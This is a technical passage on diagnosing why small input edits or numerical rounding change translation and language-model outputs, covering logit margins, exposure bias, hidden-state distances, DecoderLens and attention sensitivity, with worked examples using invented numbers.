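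The edit has to raise $b$'s logit relative to $a$'s by more than $a$'s lead. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove that, leaving exact ties aside, the chosen token changes if and only if at least one competitor meets this condition. They describe the result as elementary algebra, but it rules out some tempting explanations. For example, an edit that raises both logits by 2 has a large effect on the network but doesn't affect the choice between the two tokens. A third token that starts further behind can also win if the edit favours it strongly enough.

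Here is the "sehr" pair with invented logits:

| | "relieved" | "easier" | Lead of "relieved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 19.30 | 19.22 | 0.08 |
| Edited run | 19.20 | 19.27 | −0.07 |
| Change | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

The relative shift of 0.15 is larger than the margin of 0.08, so the output changes from "relieved" to "easier". The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "Relieved" was 1.08 times as probable as "easier" before the edit and is 0.93 times as probable after it. This small change in the probabilities makes the translation wrong.

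Beam search complicates this because it chooses between whole translations by their total log-probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "relieved" keeps its lead of 0.08 in the edited run, with a log-probability of −0.65 against −0.73 for "easier". If the rest of the sentence, "and modest", adds −1.90 after "relieved" but only −1.70 after "easier", the totals are −2.55 and −2.43. The model therefore outputs "easier", although "relieved" was ahead at the third word. The flip condition still applies, but to the totals of the two translations instead of two logits.

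To tell the two cases apart, one can rerun the pair with greedy search. If the outputs still part at the same word, the analysis of that step stands. If they don't, forced decoding can score both full translations under both inputs, which shows where in the sentence the order of their total scores reversed. Beam search can also discard a partial translation early because the edit moved its score just below the cutoff, so the software should save discarded candidates. Since Fadaee and Monz used beam search, their "sehr" example could be either case.

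### Does the model disagree with itself?

Before interpreting any of these numbers, one should check whether the model gives different outputs for identical input. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the other sentences in the same batch.

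In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), moving a text to another slot in the batch changed the logits by only about 0.00001 in a classifier built on GPT-2 and 0.000001 in one built on BERT, and it never changed a decision. Long outputs are more likely to change because they contain many decisions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that greedy decoding in 16-bit formats gave different outputs across these setups. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

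The two members of a minimal pair can easily be run under different conditions by accident. For instance, software pads the sentences in a batch to a common length, so an edit that adds a token can change the shape of the computation for every sentence. A clean setup runs each sentence alone, on the same machine, with 32-bit numbers. The control is a second run of the original input under the conditions of the edited run. If the two outputs from the original input part at the same word as the pair's outputs, the pair provides no evidence about the effect of the edit. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) applies a strict version of this control, perturbing a model's run only after an unperturbed replay has reproduced exactly the same tokens.

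Du and colleagues measured how often rounding alone changes a model's output. They ran the same models on the same prompts and the same GPU in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a wider range of values but keeps fewer significant digits. All the models were decoder-only, and the main comparison covered six with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Across mathematics and coding tasks, 49–100% of the greedy outputs differed between the formats. The 100% figure came from Qwen models that had particular trouble with BF16. Repeating a run in one format always gave the same output, and running both sides of the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic gave matching outputs on every prompt, so the number format caused the differences.

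TinyLlama, the smallest model, gave different outputs on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. The median margin was about 0.00001 at the first divergence step, compared with about 5.9 at matched steps in prompts whose outputs agreed. However, Du and colleagues also report that 30 of the 59 margins were exact ties and the other 29 were at least 0.001, which would make the median zero. The rounding error in the hidden states was no larger in the prompts that diverged, so the margin decided whether the outputs differed.

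Two studies found the same pattern in speculative decoding, where a fast method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass, which changes the rounding. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) collected 296 first divergences. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) found 47 distinct ones and measured their margins with forced decoding.

| Study | Median margin at first divergence | Median margin for comparison |
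|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | about 0.00001 | 5.9 (prompts that agreed) |
| *Vega-Fafnir* | 0.125 | 3.12 (all positions) |
| *Text Speeding Itself Up* | 0 | 3.0 (all positions) |

A margin of 3 means the leading token is about 20 times as probable as the runner-up. The replacement token also tends to be a close competitor of the one it displaces. *MarginGate* (2026) studied flips caused by changing the batch size and found that, in the Llama and Qwen chat models it tested, the displaced token always stayed among the top three candidates.

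*Vega-Fafnir*'s median of 0.125 equals the gap between neighbouring BF16 values from 16 to 32. In BF16, the invented logits 19.30 and 19.22 would both round to 19.25, and so would 19.20 and 19.27 in the edited run. Both runs would show an exact tie, and the software's tie-breaking rule would pick the word. Margins this small are only meaningful in 32-bit arithmetic.

One flipped token often changes much of what follows. In 24 of TinyLlama's 59 divergent pairs, the outputs differed in length, and the mean difference was 34 tokens. Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 19 of 100 mathematics problems switched between right and wrong, although it solved almost the same number in each format (27 and 28). But a flip can also be harmless. On coding problems, the same model produced identical text only 26% of the time, but the two programs both passed or both failed in 98% of cases. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*,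 two thirds of the divergent outputs later shared a run of at least eight tokens with the original.

### Why a changed word is a larger disturbance

These margins don't show that near-ties explain most volatility. In TinyLlama, switching formats moved a typical logit by 0.026, or roughly 0.04 for one token relative to another. A shift that small can flip only near-ties, so we should expect the flips to occur there. Changing a word replaces an entire input vector, and self-attention then mixes the new vector into the states of the other words. The resulting shift could be 0.15 or 5, and a shift of 5 can overturn a choice that was not close. Du and colleagues did not edit any inputs or test an encoder-decoder.

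Near-ties could still account for a fair share of volatile pairs, because they aren't rare. In *Vega-Fafnir*, 8.1% of positions had a margin of 0.25 or less. If a translation model were similar, a translation of 25 tokens would contain about two such positions. A modest shift could change the word at each of them, though not every edit would cause a shift in the direction needed.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) added tiny amounts of varying size to the input vectors of two decoder-only models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and observed the final hidden state. They describe three regimes. Below a threshold that depends on the input, rounding erases the change and the output stays identical to the last bit. Somewhat above the threshold, rounding errors dominate, and the output moves in erratic jumps whose size hardly depends on the direction of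 the change. For much larger changes, the effect depends on the direction, as expected of a smooth function.

Islam and colleagues measured the threshold in detail for only one prompt, "The capital of France is", where it was around $10^{-10}$. They also moved this prompt's input vectors to a point where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and recorded the top token on a fine grid of points within $10^{-8}$ of it. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, with no smooth boundary between the two tokens. They constructed this near-tie on purpose, whereas the mean margin across their ordinary prompts was between 0.5 and 1. The GPT-OSS results also come from only ten prompts per dataset.

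A word swap is many orders of magnitude larger than $10^{-8}$, so it almost certainly falls into the third regime, where the content of the change matters more than the rounding. The shift at the first divergence step of a minimal pair should therefore usually be a repeatable effect of the edit. Rounding is a serious alternative explanation only if the margin is extremely small.

### Can the decoder recover from a wrong word?

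The first divergence explains the most when the rest of the output follows from it. Akarlar (2026) argues in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* that a language model commits to a false answer almost immediately and rarely recovers. He sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small decoder-only model. Of these prompts, 27 each produced at least two correct and two false completions. "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, continued with either "Naypyidaw" or "Yangon". For 23 of the 25 prompts analysed further, the model's predictions in the correct and false runs had diverged by the step after the first sampled token.

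Akarlar then used activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run with its counterpart from another. Putting a hidden state from a false run into a correct run made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse patch corrected at most 33.3% of the false runs, while sampling again gave a correct answer in 10.4%. Averaged over all 28 layers, the first patch made the answer false in 68.5% of trials, and the reverse patch corrected it in 16.0%.

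The asymmetry is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. Each rate rests on 24 trials, and the headline figures come from the best of 28 layers. The rate for correcting a run at layer 20, one step after the prompt, appears in different parts of the results as 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%, so the noise is about as large as the effect. Akarlar ran control patches only for corrections, so the results don't show how often an unrelated hidden state would also have spoiled a correct answer, and breaking a computation is generally easier than repairing it. The experiment also compares random samples from identical prompts, not edited inputs.

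Early instability doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tracked how abruptly the token probabilities changed from one step to the next, and how uncertain they were, while decoder-only models of up to 8 billion parameters answered reasoning questions. Strong instability predicted wrong answers moderately well, but an early peak often preceded a correct answer, while a late one more often preceded a wrong one. These are correlations, and they may not carry over to translation, because a reasoning model can correct itself in later steps, whereas a translation decoder that has written "I am easier" cannot take the word back.

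In machine translation, the older form of this idea is exposure bias, the mismatch between the correct prefixes a model sees in training and the self-generated ones it sees in use. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested it on encoder-decoder Transformers trained on German–English medical texts. Using a form of forced decoding, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of each German sentence's correct translation with those it gave to a random English sentence of the same length. On texts from other fields, such as law and film subtitles, the correct translation was clearly more probable only during the first few steps. After that, the unrelated sentence was about as probable, so a decoder that starts badly can continue with almost no loss of probability.

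One such model translated "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So hearken not to those who deny") as "Do not drive or use machines". The "not" corresponds to "nicht" in the German, but the rest resembles a warning on a medicine packet. Annotators found this kind of fluent but unrelated output in 33–35% of translations of texts from unfamiliar fields and in 1–2% of translations of medical texts. When Wang and Sennrich continued training with an objective that scores the model's own complete translations, the rate on unfamiliar fields fell to 26–29%. Exposure bias is therefore part of the explanation, but most of the hallucinations remained.

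In their results for the better of the two baseline models, hallucinations also rose with beam size, from 27% with greedy search to 33% with a beam of 4 and 39% with a beam of 50. A wider beam keeps more poor beginnings, and one followed by highly probable tokens can end up with the highest total score.

Researchers have long disputed how much exposure bias matters in general. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) accepted that errors propagate but argued that the literature overstated the effect. Translations into English tend to get worse from left to right, as error propagation predicts, but in Japanese the right-hand part is more accurate, so the structure of the language must matter more. Comparing training and use at the same position partly separates error propagation from language structure. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding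 Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) made this comparison and found that translation errors accumulated over the decoding steps when the model read its own output.

Later work turned this comparison into a measure. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) defines exposure bias as accumulated error and concludes that models trained on correct prefixes do suffer from it. In the version that *DistillLens* (2026) uses for small models trained to imitate larger ones, $R(l)$ is the small model's total error over $l$ tokens when it reads its own prefixes, and $\epsilon(l)$ is its average error per token when it reads the larger model's prefixes. The excess error is

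$$R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)$$

This gap would be zero if prefixes made no difference. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a model that processes images and text, using 1,000 examples with answers longer than 100 tokens, and found that the gap widened with length.

Translation experiments point to the decoder's reliance on its prefix. In *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), ordinarily trained models relied less on the source sentence as the prefix got longer, especially when the prefix was random. Training partly on the model's own predictions reduced this effect but made translations much worse when the prefix was correct. Some reliance on the prefix is necessary, because a decoder needs it to keep a sentence grammatical.

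For a volatile pair, these averages matter less than what the decoder does after its first wrong word. After "I am easier and", the model still correctly wrote "modest", so it was still using the source sentence. After "a 45-year-old coach", it wrote "as a passenger", which made the coach a passenger and left out the elderly passengers. Forcing the decoder to start with the original prefix, up to "a coach", on the edited input would show whether it then includes them.

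### Telling a near-tie from a large shift

The margin in the original run isn't enough to classify a pair. One also needs the lead of the same two tokens in the edited run, under the same prefix, and something to compare the shift with. The control pairs provide this: how far does the lead of the top token over the runner-up usually move in them? Suppose the typical movement is 0.2, and repeating the original input moves it by no more than 0.0001. Three volatile pairs might then look like this (all numbers invented):

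| Lead in original run | Lead in edited run | Relative shift | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.15 | Near-tie |
| 4.00 | −0.50 | 4.50 | Large shift |
| 0.08 | −4.00 | 4.08 | Large shift despite a small margin |

In the first pair, the edit shifted the margin between the two words no more than such edits usually do, and the output changed only because the words were almost equally probable to begin with. The last pair had the same margin in the original run, but the edit shifted it about 20 times as far as usual. The original margin alone therefore can't distinguish the two pairs.

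To confirm the classification, one can replace "sehr" with other adverbs and measure the lead of "relieved" over "easier" each time. If the lead stays close to zero and changes sign with no clear pattern, the pair is a near-tie. If a particular word always moves the lead far in the same direction, that word has a specific effect. Only one of the four "sehr" sentences produced "relieved", but without the logits, this fits either case.

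With a near-tie, searching the network for the origin of a shift of 0.15 is of little use, because the stable pairs contain shifts just as large. It is more useful to ask why "easier" was nearly as probable as "relieved", which depends on what the model learned about "erleichtert" rather than on the edit. A shift of 4.5 is worth tracing, and it must already be present in the decoder's last hidden state, because the logits are computed directly from that state.

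## Comparing the hidden states of the two runs

Call the decoder's last hidden state at the first divergence step $h$ in the original run and $h'$ in the edited run, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows of the output matrix that produce the logits of "relieved" and "easier". The lead of "relieved" then changes by exactly

$$\Delta m=(w_a-w_b)\cdot(h'-h)$$

Only the part of $h'-h$ that points along $w_a-w_b$ affects the choice between the two words. In a model with 512 numbers per state, the states can differ in the 511 perpendicular directions without changing the difference between the two words' scores.

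No formula this simple exists for earlier layers, because later layers transform the difference before it reaches the output, so one compares the states layer by layer. Both decoders get the same prefix, here "I am", and the software saves every layer's states for all the source tokens and for "am". The state at "am" is needed because the decoder predicts the third word from it. One then matches the tokens of the two inputs, measures the distance between the matched states in each layer, and repeats the measurement on the control pairs.

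### Edits that change the tokens

Matching is easy if the edit replaces one token with another, but changing a single letter can turn one token into several. The toy vocabulary described earlier splits "lower" into "low" and "er". If the word is misspelled "lawer", the merge that builds "low" no longer applies, so the word becomes "l", "a", "w" and "er".

*TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tested such changes on computer programs, where the tokens can change while the meaning stays the same. Six of its 24 rules change the naming style, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". The other 18 insert a space where Java or Python ignores it. Nine decoder-only models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters then fixed, summarised or translated the programs, and automatic tests checked the results. In one case, adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" changed the tokens from ".factor" and "ial"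 to "." and " factorial", and the model's translation of the program went from wrong to right.

On average, the result flipped between correct and incorrect for 9.3% of the programs that a naming rule changed and 8.3% of those that a spacing rule changed. Average accuracy moved much less. For the largest model in each family, Li and colleagues also compared programs in which the rule split at least one name differently with programs in which it didn't:

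| Model | Naming rules, same split | Naming rules, new split | Spacing rules, same split | Spacing rules, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 8.1% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.6% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 7.1% |

In every comparison, results flipped more often when at least one name was split differently. Some of that difference could come from the programs themselves, since longer programs contain more names that can split differently and may also be harder. But 5–8% of results flipped even when every name kept its split, so changes in how names are split can't be the only cause.

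Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the Qwen model's hidden states before and after the rewrite, at the end of each changed stretch of code. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity started near 0 at the input layer, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and dropped again in the last. They conclude that the problem starts in the early layers. But different tokens have different input vectors, so a low value at the input is unavoidable, and the curves don't separate the programs that flipped from those that didn't.

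The similarity stayed low in the middle layers too for two spacing rules, one that puts a space inside empty parentheses and one that puts a space between a closing parenthesis and a dot. Li and colleagues infer that the model treats the original and rewritten versions as different in meaning. The rarity of the rewritten forms could also explain the low similarity, because on GitHub they are at most 0.14% as frequent as the originals. The rule from the ".factorial" example produces much more common code, 16% as frequent as the original in Java and 38% in Python. It was still among the rules that caused the most flips, and Li and colleagues don't list it among those with low similarity. Similar states in the middle layers therefore don't guarantee a stable output, although the similarities come from one model and the flip rates are averages over nine models.

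Encoder-decoders also build words from subwords, so the same problem can arise in translation. Training on varied segmentations is one possible remedy. The first step in comparing a minimal pair is to print both token sequences. If the edited word splits differently, its states have no exact counterparts. Li and colleagues used the last token of the changed stretch, which makes sense in a decoder-only model because only the last piece of a word can take up information from all the others. In an encoder, every piece can do so, and averaging over the pieces also works.

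The two designs also differ in which states the edit can change. In a decoder-only model, a token receives information only from the tokens before it. "Erleichtert" comes before "sehr" in the "sehr" pair, so its states would be identical in both runs at every layer, and the edit could affect only later positions. An encoder's self-attention works in both directions, so the edit can change the state of every word in the sentence.

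### Measuring how far apart two states are

The cosine similarity of two states is their dot product divided by their lengths. The normalised distance first scales both vectors to length 1 and then measures the distance between them, so it depends only on the angle:

$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|},\qquad d(h,h')=\left\|\frac{h}{\|h\|}-\frac{h'}{\|h'\|}\right\|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(h,h')}$$

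The normalised distance lies between 0 and 2. The plain distance $\|h'-h\|$ has no upper limit, because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Two states with a cosine of 0.9 have a normalised distance of 0.45. Their plain distance is also 0.45 if both have length 1, but 45 if both have length 100. The length of the states can change from layer to layer, so a growing plain distance doesn't prove that the states of the two runs increasingly differ in direction.

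Cosine similarity can mislead as well, because a few large entries can dominate it. Suppose one of a state's 512 entries is 100 in both runs, while the other 511 are about 1 in size and unrelated between the runs. The large entry adds 10,000 to the dot product, and the products of the other entries roughly cancel out. The cosine is then about 10,000/10,511, or 0.95, although only one entry matches. Subtracting each entry's average over many sentences before comparing the states removes the effect of a constant entry like this one.

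Neither measure has a natural threshold at which two states count as far apart, so the result needs a comparison with the control pairs. A fair control has the same kind of edit, at about the same distance from the word one is measuring. The table shows what the normalised distances for the "sehr" pair might look like (all numbers invented):

| Layer and token | "Sehr" pair | Range in control pairs |
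|---|---|---|
| Encoder layer 1, "erleichtert" | 0.06 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Encoder layer 3, "erleichtert" | 0.14 | 0.08–0.20 |
| Encoder layer 6, "erleichtert" | 0.41 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Decoder layer 6, "am" | 0.55 | 0.12–0.30 |

The distance also grows with depth in the control pairs, so growth alone means little. For the "sehr" pair, the distance leaves the normal range between the third and sixth encoder layers, so a closer search should begin there. A distance that stayed within the normal range throughout would have been consistent with a near-tie.

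### Reading the states as words

A distance doesn't show what has changed in a state. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, shows this roughly for decoders. It multiplies the state from an intermediate layer by the final output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a logit for every word. This works reasonably well because each layer adds its result to its input, so the states approach their final form gradually. For a minimal pair, one can plot the logit of "relieved" minus the logit of "easier" at each decoder layer in both runs and see where the two curves separate.

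The logit lens can't read an encoder, because no such chain of additions connects the encoder's states to the output matrix. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, solved this by using the whole decoder as the reading device. They stop the encoder at layer $i$ and let the decoder's cross-attention use that layer's states in place of the last layer's:

$$\text{DecoderLens}(x,i)=\text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}_i(x))\big)$$

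Here $f$ is the normalisation that the model ordinarily applies to the encoder's last states. The method needs no further training, and the decoder produces complete sentences. Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder trained to follow instructions, "What is the capital of Colombia?" For the version with 3 billion parameters, the outputs at different depths were:

| Encoder layer | Output |
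|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 (last) | bogota |

Langedijk and colleagues asked for the capital city of each of the 193 member states of the United Nations, once with normal capitalisation and once entirely in lower case. With normal capitalisation, all three sizes of the model answered best when the decoder read from an intermediate encoder layer. In lower case, the last layer was always the best. The tokeniser split 188 of the country names into several subwords in lower case, but only 87 with normal capitalisation. The researchers suspect that the encoder has to assemble a split name before it can find the capital city, which would take more layers. One could test this by comparing split and unsplit names within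 the normally capitalised questions. The edit also lower-cased the rest of the question, so the two versions are not a minimal pair. Still, the result shows that a change with no effect on the meaning can alter what the decoder can read from each encoder layer.

"DecoderLens: Layerwise Interpretation of Encoder-Decoder Transformers" reports that in translation, the middle encoder layers of NLLB already approximate the final output well. For the "sehr" pair, one would run DecoderLens on both inputs at every encoder layer and note the first layer where "easier" replaces "relieved".

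The decoder was trained only on states from the last layer, so its output needs to be read cautiously. Langedijk and colleagues also trained a small encoder-decoder to find true-or-false values that satisfy logical formulas. When the decoder read states from the first two encoder layers, its answers were correct no more often than random guesses among well-formed answers. It also wrote well-formed answers when its input was random noise. A fluent sentence from an early layer may therefore come mostly from what the decoder learned in training. Differences between the two runs are safer evidence than either output alone, especially if the control pairs don't show them.

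### Does a large distance explain a changed output?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect distances to output probabilities with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. They treat the log-probability of the next token $y$ as a function of the hidden state at some layer. If two prompts with the same meaning have the states $h$ and $h'$, then

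$$\log p(y\mid h')-\log p(y\mid h)\approx g\cdot(h'-h)$$

where the gradient $g$ lists how fast the log-probability changes with each entry of $h$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

$$|g\cdot(h'-h)|\le\|g\|\,\|h'-h\|$$

Liu and Chu computed this bound for 11 decoder-only models with up to 4 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between states rose from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, and the bound rose across the layers in all 11 models. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, which leaves room for large differences in the output.

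Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting errors such as extra spaces or a letter in the wrong case, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Liu and Chu attribute this order to segmentation, because typing errors break up the most tokens. They also compared replacing a token with a synonym to shifting the tokens out of alignment, but their main text and appendix give opposite results for which moves the states further.

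A large upper bound doesn't imply a large change. The approximate change is

$$g\cdot(h'-h)=\|g\|\,\|h'-h\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that the gradient has length 0.05 and the states are 70 apart. The bound is 3.5, enough to make a token 33 times as probable. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.02, however, the change is only 0.07, or about 7%. A cosine that small would be nothing unusual: two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3000}$, or 0.018.

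For a minimal pair, it is therefore better to compute the dot product itself, using the gradient of the lead $z_a-z_b$ instead of one token's log-probability. At the last layer, this gradient is $w_a-w_b$ and the result is exact. At earlier layers, one can check the predicted shift in the lead against the actual shift in the logits. If they disagree badly, the two states are too far apart for a linear approximation. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors, and with distances around 70 it isn't clear that their bound limits the actual change at all.

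Liu and Chu's claim that language models push similar inputs apart rests on a contrast with ResNet-101, an image classifier in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through the first three of four stages. But they scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring, so those distances could not exceed 2. They can't have done the same to the Llama states, since they report a distance of 70. Some or all of the growth in distance between the Llama states could come from the vectors getting longer while the angle between them stayed the same. This would help reconcile their result with that of Li and colleagues, who found that cosine similarity rose towards the middle layers, though the two studies measured different models at different tokens.

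Liu and Chu also report that, within each model family, models with a higher average bound changed their answers more often between templates. Each family has only two or three models, so this is weak evidence. In a more direct test, they used activation patching to copy the hidden state from one prompt's run into the other prompt's run. On one set of science questions, the average difference in log-probability for Qwen1.5-4B was 2.49. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters. The other models followed the same pattern.

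This test shows that the states carry the difference in output, but not that the distance between them causes it, because copying a state copies everything in it. Overwriting the state just before the output removes the whole difference in any network, so we should expect the reduction to grow with depth anyway. A more specific test would remove only the part of $h'-h$ that lies along the gradient and compare the effect with removing an equally large part in another direction.

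### How sensitive attention can be

The sensitivity of a single attention layer has a precise mathematical description. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $K$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

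Three tokens are enough to see why. Let each be a single number, $x$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the learned weights to 1. If $x=0$, all the attention scores of the first token are zero, so it weights the three tokens equally and its output is their mean, 0. A small change in $x$ moves the scores of the other two tokens apart in proportion to $s$, and the shifted weights then multiply values of size $s$. Near $x=0$, the output therefore changes at the rate

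$$\frac{2s^2+1}{3}$$

The rate is 1 for $s=1$ and 67 for $s=10$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 0.1 when $s=1$ and to about 5.8 when $s=10$. A small change in one token's query can change the output more when the other tokens differ more from each other.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that attention's lack of a global Lipschitz constant hardly matters in practice, because a model has a finite set of possible inputs. Attention has a Lipschitz constant when inputs stay within a bounded range, but Kim and colleagues note that the constant depends on the range. They also designed an attention layer that scores tokens by distance instead of by dot product. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for inputs of any size, provided that queries and keys share one matrix.

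The worst-case magnification of a small difference also depends on text length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a local bound on it proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens of limited size. The values measured in BERT and GPT-2 grew only like $n^{1/4}$ on real text, but reached $\sqrt{n}$ growth on specially constructed inputs. At these rates, a real text 16 times as long would double the measured value and quadruple the bound. A more recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), similarly describes attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz, with a bound that grows with the length and size of the input.

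BERT's self-attention is bidirectional, like a translation encoder's, so the result probably applies to translation encoders too. These analyses concern self-attention, not cross-attention. They also describe the worst direction in which a state could move, and an ordinary edit may not move it that way. Bounds for a whole network are even looser because they are calculated by multiplying the constants of its parts. If six layers can each at most double a change, the bound is a factor of 64, even if no real edit moves the state in the worst direction at all six layers.

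### Where a disturbance grows and where it shrinks

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how each part of a layer affects a small disturbance. They used two decoder-only models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. In attention, the change in the output has two parts:

$$\delta Y=(\delta A)\,XW+A\,(\delta X)\,W$$

The matrix $X$ contains the token states, $A$ contains the attention weights, and $W$ combines the value and output matrices. The first term comes from the shift in the attention weights, and it produced the jump to 5.8 in the three-token example. It would vanish if each token put all its weight on a single other token, but in these models the weights stayed well spread out. The second term averages the changes in the tokens. An average can't be larger than the largest change, so this term can magnify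 a disturbance only through the fixed matrix $W$.

In every layer, attention and the feed-forward network each magnified a disturbance in the worst-case direction. The feed-forward network also magnified disturbances in random directions on average, except in the first few layers.

Normalisation counteracts this growth mainly where the states have already become large. It divides the state by its typical entry size and removes the part of the disturbance that points along the state. If the typical entry is 10, the disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size or less, but if the entries are smaller than 1, the division magnifies it.

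Jaca and colleagues give two accounts of the residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Their abstract says that these connections counteract the growth, while the main text says that they carry the disturbance forward. The mathematics supports the main text. If a disturbance $\delta$ enters a block and the block responds with $\delta_F$, the squared length of the sum is

$$\|\delta+\delta_F\|^2=\|\delta\|^2+\|\delta_F\|^2+2\,\delta\cdot\delta_F$$

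If a disturbance has length 1 and the response has length 0.5, their sum has length 1.5 when they point the same way, 1.12 when they are at right angles, and 0.5 when they point in opposite directions. The connection passes the disturbance on unchanged, so only an opposing response can shrink it.

This part of the result may not carry over to older translation models. Jaca and colleagues studied models that normalise the input of each block but not the running sum, so the states can grow longer with depth. The original Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues normalises the sum after every block, which limits the length of the states. A steady rise in plain distance would be more informative in such a model than in Llama, because longer states would be a less likely cause.

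Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the input vector of one token. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, it was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change, as a linear approximation predicts. Liu and Chu found no such decline in the last layers of Llama-3.2-3B, but they compared whole prompts with different wordings. Swapping a word in a minimal pair also changes the input far more than these random changes do.

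In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the model at first chose identical tokens in both, often for a long time, although the hidden states differed. The distance between the hidden states sometimes fell during this period. Once one token differed, the runs separated quickly. Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a sign of chaos, although the distance grew in jumps and not at the steady exponential rate of a textbook chaotic system.

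When the model could attend to only a limited number of earlier tokens, some pairs of runs never separated, because the altered prompt left the attention window before any generated token had changed. In a standard encoder-decoder, the edited source sentence can't become inaccessible this way, because the decoder can access it through cross-attention at every step.

### Information that the model may not use

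A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from hidden states. Usama and Chang (2026) used probes in *The System Prompt Illusion* to study how 17 instruction-tuned language models respond to different system prompts, the instructions placed before a user's message. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they took the difference between the hidden states with and without an instruction and trained a probe to identify which of five kinds of instruction the model had received. The probe was right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing.

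They also compared the states using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the states of the same tokens under two prompts, one token per row, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same geometric arrangement in both runs, even if the whole arrangement has been rotated or rescaled. For some kinds of instruction, it stayed close to 1 in almost every layer, although the probe could still identify them. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode these instructions without reorganising their computation.

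However, the difference between the runs can still matter when CKA is near 1. Usama and Chang show that CKA falls only with the square of a small disturbance, so a 10% change in the states lowers it by roughly 1%. A rotation of the states leaves CKA at 1 but can change what the later layers compute, because their weights are fixed. The result can also depend on the choice of measure. CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with another measure of geometric arrangement, but only 0.03 with cosine similarity. The position-by-position distances described above are more suitable for the small edits in a minimal pair.

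The probe's success also provides little evidence about why a word changed. A probe trained on an encoder's states could probably detect at every layer whether the German sentence contained "sehr". But it would work just as well on the stable control pairs, where the presence of "sehr" doesn't change the rest of the translation.

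## Comparing attention weights, and what they leave out

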